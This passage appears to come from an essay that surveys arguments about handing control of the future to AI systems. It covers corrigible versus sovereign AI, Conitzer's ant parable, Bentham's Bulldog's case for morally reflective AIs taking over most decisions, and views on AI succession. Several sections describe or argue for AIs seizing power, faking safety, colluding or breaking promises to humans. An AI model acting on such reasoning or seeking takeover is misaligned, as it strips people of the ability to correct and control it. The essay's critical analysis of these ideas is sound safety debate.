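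In the good outcome here, people might live very well for a very long time, but AIs would decide what happens to nearly everything else, so even this would not be a human-centred handover.

### An AI people trust and an AI they can correct

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it optimised hard for them, but he denies that people need to build such an AI. He uses Yudkowsky's terms to distinguish a "sovereign" AI from a "corrigible" one. A sovereign AI has goals so good that people can let it optimise the future without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI may have flawed goals but follows instructions safely, which includes letting people switch it off or retrain it.

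He points out that, by the usual arguments, a sovereign AI would take over the world even if its goals were perfect, because it could do more good with power than without it. People might love the result, but they would no longer be in charge.

A corrigible AI can have much stranger motives, because the motives that matter most are about actions rather than distant outcomes. It checks whether each option would break its instructions or deceive somebody, and rejects those that would. Its concepts only have to sort options correctly in the situations it meets.

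Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. Image classifiers label most new photographs correctly, even though they do not process images of cats as we do and specially altered pictures can cause them to make mistakes that a person would not. Producing the most catlike image possible is a harder test, because the search for that image will exploit every oddity in how the system represents cats.

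He also imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI could still refuse to lie its way to power, because lying to gain power may violate schmonesty too. Two honest people can disagree about strange hypotheticals, and we don't conclude that one of them is dangerous. Even where the concepts differ, seizing the world is unlikely to be the most schmonest thing to do, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

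The cat comparison is incomplete, though, because a classifier doesn't search for inputs it will misjudge. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans for making its owner rich. A hundred of them involve seizing power, and the AI's aversion to this rules out 99 of those. If it chose at random among the remaining 901 plans, it would almost never pick the dangerous one. But if it chooses the most profitable plan, and seizing power is more profitable than the alternatives, it will pick the dangerous one every time.

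Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two biggest. The other is how strong to make the aversion, since a big enough prize will outweigh a weak one, but too strong an aversion will make the AI too cautious to be useful. He also worries that an AI with alien drives might pretend to be safe, that its concept of lying might no longer fit the world as it comes to understand it differently, and that very intelligent minds may be strongly inclined to pursue their own aims.

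His optimism is mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He hopes they will help researchers find a better way to build superintelligence. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power might work, but it "seems extremely dangerous" to him.

A corrigible AI therefore suits a future in which humans keep making the decisions. Its goals can be less human because somebody gives it instructions and can step in when it misunderstands them. After a handover, nobody could do that.

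### What would it mean to serve ants?

Instructions might also stop being useful if the gap in ability became large enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants themselves understand it, and asks whether this would serve the ants well. He answers in seven short memoirs by humans who live under different arrangements.

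| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but learn nothing about disease and watch colonies collapse |
| Whatever satisfies their urge to kill anteaters near colonies | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| Study the world freely, but act as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
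| Only give the ants information | They can tell ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants and their anthills unchanged | They fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
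| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about ant preferences and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

In most of these stories, the ants' concepts limit the help they can get. People could suffer in the same way if they let an AI act only on plans they understood and then met a danger they could not understand. The anteater farms illustrate the opposite mistake, which is letting an AI act on plans people don't understand. Ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not have foreseen the farms or understood them afterwards.

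The council tries to avoid both mistakes, but an ant with opinions about relativity would hardly be an ant any more. Conitzer suspects the council would end up following its own ideas about what is good for ants. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, has the same problem if the AI knows vastly more than any person could.

The ants are safest when the humans treat the anthill as sacred. The humans don't have to share any of the ants' tastes, as long as they leave the anthill alone and protect it from harm. Conitzer grants that some readers may find this outcome acceptable, but he is uneasy about devoting a whole universe to one species that doesn't know what a planet is.

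The ant analogy may make our position look worse than it is. Unlike ants, people can state wishes that cover situations they have never imagined, such as "don't kill us" and "ask before you change how we live". A patient can sensibly agree to an operation without understanding the biochemistry. Conitzer doubts that we could come to understand everything important, even given enough time and help, partly because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Yet they have made reasonable decisions about lasers and computer chips, which depend on it.

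### The case for morally reflective AIs

Conitzer suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that people would have to solve the rest of philosophy to do it really well. Bentham's Bulldog would give that job to the AIs. In a June 2026 essay, he gives three reasons to expect them to make better decisions than people. Developers can train AIs to be more virtuous than evolution made us. A superintelligence would be better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide up outer space without a wasteful race. And some decisions may have to come faster than any human can make them.

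He also thinks most of the possible value of the future depends on a few difficult moral questions. He guesses that a world optimised for a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% of one optimised for the correct view. He also guesses that a world nobody steers on moral grounds would be worth less than 10% of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the best. He expects that if people stay in charge, nobody will steer the world on moral grounds.

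These figures are guesses, but they make value fragility an argument for handover, since humans could also miss nearly all possible value by aiming at something slightly wrong or not aiming at all. He adds that nearly every past society did things we now find appalling. Ours may be doing the same to wild animals, and could do it to digital minds on a much larger scale. Good advice might not be enough, because people often ignore moral arguments that would require them to give something up.

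If there are no moral truths to find, he wants the AIs to act like a parliament, with seats divided according to the views people would hold after careful reflection. If 50% of people would want the greatest total welfare, 30% would care only about particular people and 20% would set a minimum level of welfare for new lives, those views would get 50%, 30% and 20% of the seats.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

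- People have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either because they behave well when they could get away with misbehaving or because researchers can read their motives directly.
- They are good at philosophy, care about finding moral truths and sometimes hold views that people do not.
- They are willing to change their values in response to new evidence and do not want to lock in their present ones.
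- Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons, unlike those of current models.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
- They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and have then advised humans on the most important decisions for some time.

These conditions are mostly about how an AI forms its values and when it changes them, so they require it to think like a very good human philosopher. It doesn't have to want what people want now, and it can reach conclusions that no human has reached.

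That makes the conditions hard to check. A commenter at Forethought asked whether an AI that decided human values were wrong would then be misaligned and have a reason to take control. Under this proposal, the AI would be doing its job, which is to pursue whatever is best. But then people could not treat a departure from human values as a warning sign, even though it is the sign they could see most easily.

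Bentham's Bulldog concedes in his follow-up essay that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

He offers a compromise for people who would dislike the AIs' conclusions. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and the AIs would use the rest of the universe for whatever is morally best. Both sides could get nearly all they want, because most people care mainly about what happens near Earth and distant galaxies take an extremely long time to reach. He admits that people might still be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

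### Consent, enforcement and lock-in

Most people have not agreed to a handover. Bentham's Bulldog answers this objection with his comparison to representative democracy, and adds that few people mind that children can't vote. He suspects democracy is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. He also expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so denying them a say would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would.

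The comparison with representatives is weak because voters can dismiss their representatives. The argument about numbers is also less simple than it looks, because not creating a mind doesn't disenfranchise it. People could therefore decide how many digital minds to create before giving them the power to outvote everyone else.

In the comments at Forethought, a reader pointed out that states and companies control AIs in a way they cannot control people, and could mass-produce digital voters who shared their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under such control would not be virtuous. The reader replied that the owners could make them virtuous to get them the vote, then rewrite them.

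Another reader argued that most people already have almost no influence over how their country is run, but they do have some control over their own lives and might have more under a good AI. This may be the best answer to the worry about consent. It would reassure many people, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants humanity as a whole to choose its future.

Even if people agreed to the division of space, nobody could enforce it against a superintelligence that wanted to break it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on any plan, with investigators checking for collusion. If the handover came early, he would also like a legal process for humans to take power back. These safeguards would help against one faulty AI, but less so if all the AIs had the same fault, which is a real possibility because models' preferences seem to grow more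 alike as they become more capable. The legal process would also work only if the AIs obeyed it.

An AI would give up very little by leaving the human share alone, but that would not be enough to ensure that it did. An AI that wanted as much total value as possible would, like the one that maximises (1 − h) + w × h, also want our solar system if it could use it better than we do. To honour the deal, it would have to keep promises to people who could not punish it for breaking them.

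A handover might also be permanent, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control carries the same risk, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. He compares a human veto over a superintelligence to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the beginner and Carlsen agree about what counts as winning, whereas people may want a veto because they are unsure whether the AI has the right goals.

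The risks are also less equal than he suggests, because humans who keep power can hand it over later but could not take it back from a superintelligence that refused to return it. Waiting therefore leaves more options open, as long as it is reasonably safe.

### Compared with what?

Bentham's Bulldog points out that human values will change enormously over long periods unless somebody freezes them, so it would be unfair to compare a handover with a future in which people's present values last for ever. Freezing them would be frightening too, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on everyone after them. He expects that without deliberate steering, the values that spread most efficiently will dominate, which is close to Hanson's prediction.

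Small changes in values can add up over generations. Suppose each generation agrees with its parents on 95% of important moral questions, and the changes are independent. After 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, only 13% of the original answers would remain unchanged (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). Every parent would have recognised their children's values, but the first and last generations might be appalled by each other. People who accept this kind of gradual change in human history cannot demand that an AI keep today's values for a thousand years.

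But an AI's values could change as much in far less time. If it revised them that much every month, 40 rounds would take a little over three years. People alive at the handover would see all of the change, and no generation would grow up partway through it and find the next step natural. Human values might also change quickly once AIs can design persuasive messages and drugs for each individual.

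The drift in human values has also had limits. People in every century have had bodies that feel pain, children who need years of care, and neighbours they depend on. An AI may have none of these to keep its values close to ours. Bentham's Bulldog is right that changing values are not a disadvantage specific to handover, but some changes would take us much further from anything we care about than others.

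Carlsmith also uses humans as a baseline by asking which of them would pass if an AI's values had to be exactly right. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would lose nearly all value. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who only wants to prevent suffering agree about most everyday matters, but if each could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. On the strictest standard, you could not even trust yourself after reading a book that changed your mind slightly.

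He still thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. People with different values have been able to live together partly because none of them has ever had the power to optimise everything. So if a handover divided power among many AIs, their goals might not need to match human values so exactly. But dividing power would help only if some of the AIs cared about things people value, since adding an AI that only wants staples to one that only wants paperclips would make the future no better for us.

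### Strange futures and empty ones

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on silicon and have nothing like human values. They think people should build superintelligence one day and would find it dystopian to lock civilisation into twenty-first-century values, though they are often taken to want humans to rule for ever. They oppose building superintelligence soon because they expect the result to be empty.

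Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer says he isn't worried about AI because he values complexity, and an AI's goals will surely be complex. The AI then kills everyone, destroys the alien civilisations it meets and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human and hardly ever say the same thing twice, so the new universe is very complex. But neither the puppets nor the AI feel anything, and nobody is watching.

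A valuable future could look just as odd. Digital minds might share their memories in groups of a thousand and spend centuries on an art form that no human could follow. We might not understand anything they did, but somebody would be there to enjoy it. However strange a future looks to us, whether it is empty depends on whether anyone in it has a life that goes well for them.

Some people who would welcome non-human successors don't insist on this difference. The same page quotes Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. It also cites a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best winning, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. But the winner of such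 a competition might not be conscious, as in Bostrom's scenario of a rich society of mindless modules.

Other supporters of succession set conditions. Bentham's Bulldog says he prefers what Daniel Faggella calls a "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom", but he wants the successor to be wise and moral. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more about how likely a strange but wonderful future is than about whether one is possible.

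Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone who loves variety has reason to object to some AIs' goals, even though objecting can seem narrow-minded. Most possible minds do not value variety, and one with a head start could take all the resources and prevent any other civilisation from arising. So to produce a diverse future, an AI would need to care about minds unlike its own, which is a rather specific value that some humans hold.

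### Matching the goals to the handover

The harder an AI optimises for its goals, and the less able people are to correct it, the more those goals have to resemble ours. It also matters in what ways they resemble ours.

| Arrangement | What the AI's goals must be like |
|---|---|
| Humans decide, and AI follows instructions safely | Its motives can be strange, as long as it rejects attempts to gain power in the situations it actually meets |
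| AIs decide nearly everything but leave humans a share | They must care about living people in a way that makes a small share worth giving, and their other goals can be alien |
| Humans keep nearby space, and AIs use the rest for whatever is best | They must keep promises to people who can't enforce them, and want distant space to go to something good |
| AIs govern by roughly present human values | They must include everything people consider essential, in roughly the right proportions, and apply it sensibly to new cases |
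| Morally reflective AIs govern | Their ways of reasoning and changing their minds must be ones that people would trust, though their conclusions may be surprising |
| One AI optimises the whole future without correction | If value is fragile, its goals must be almost exactly right |
| AI successors replace humanity | They need no human tastes, but they must care about conscious beings and leave room for minds unlike their own |

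An AI could meet one of the harder standards and still fail an easier one. For example, it might have excellent judgement about what to do with a billion galaxies, and for that reason see no point in keeping a promise to leave one small solar system alone.
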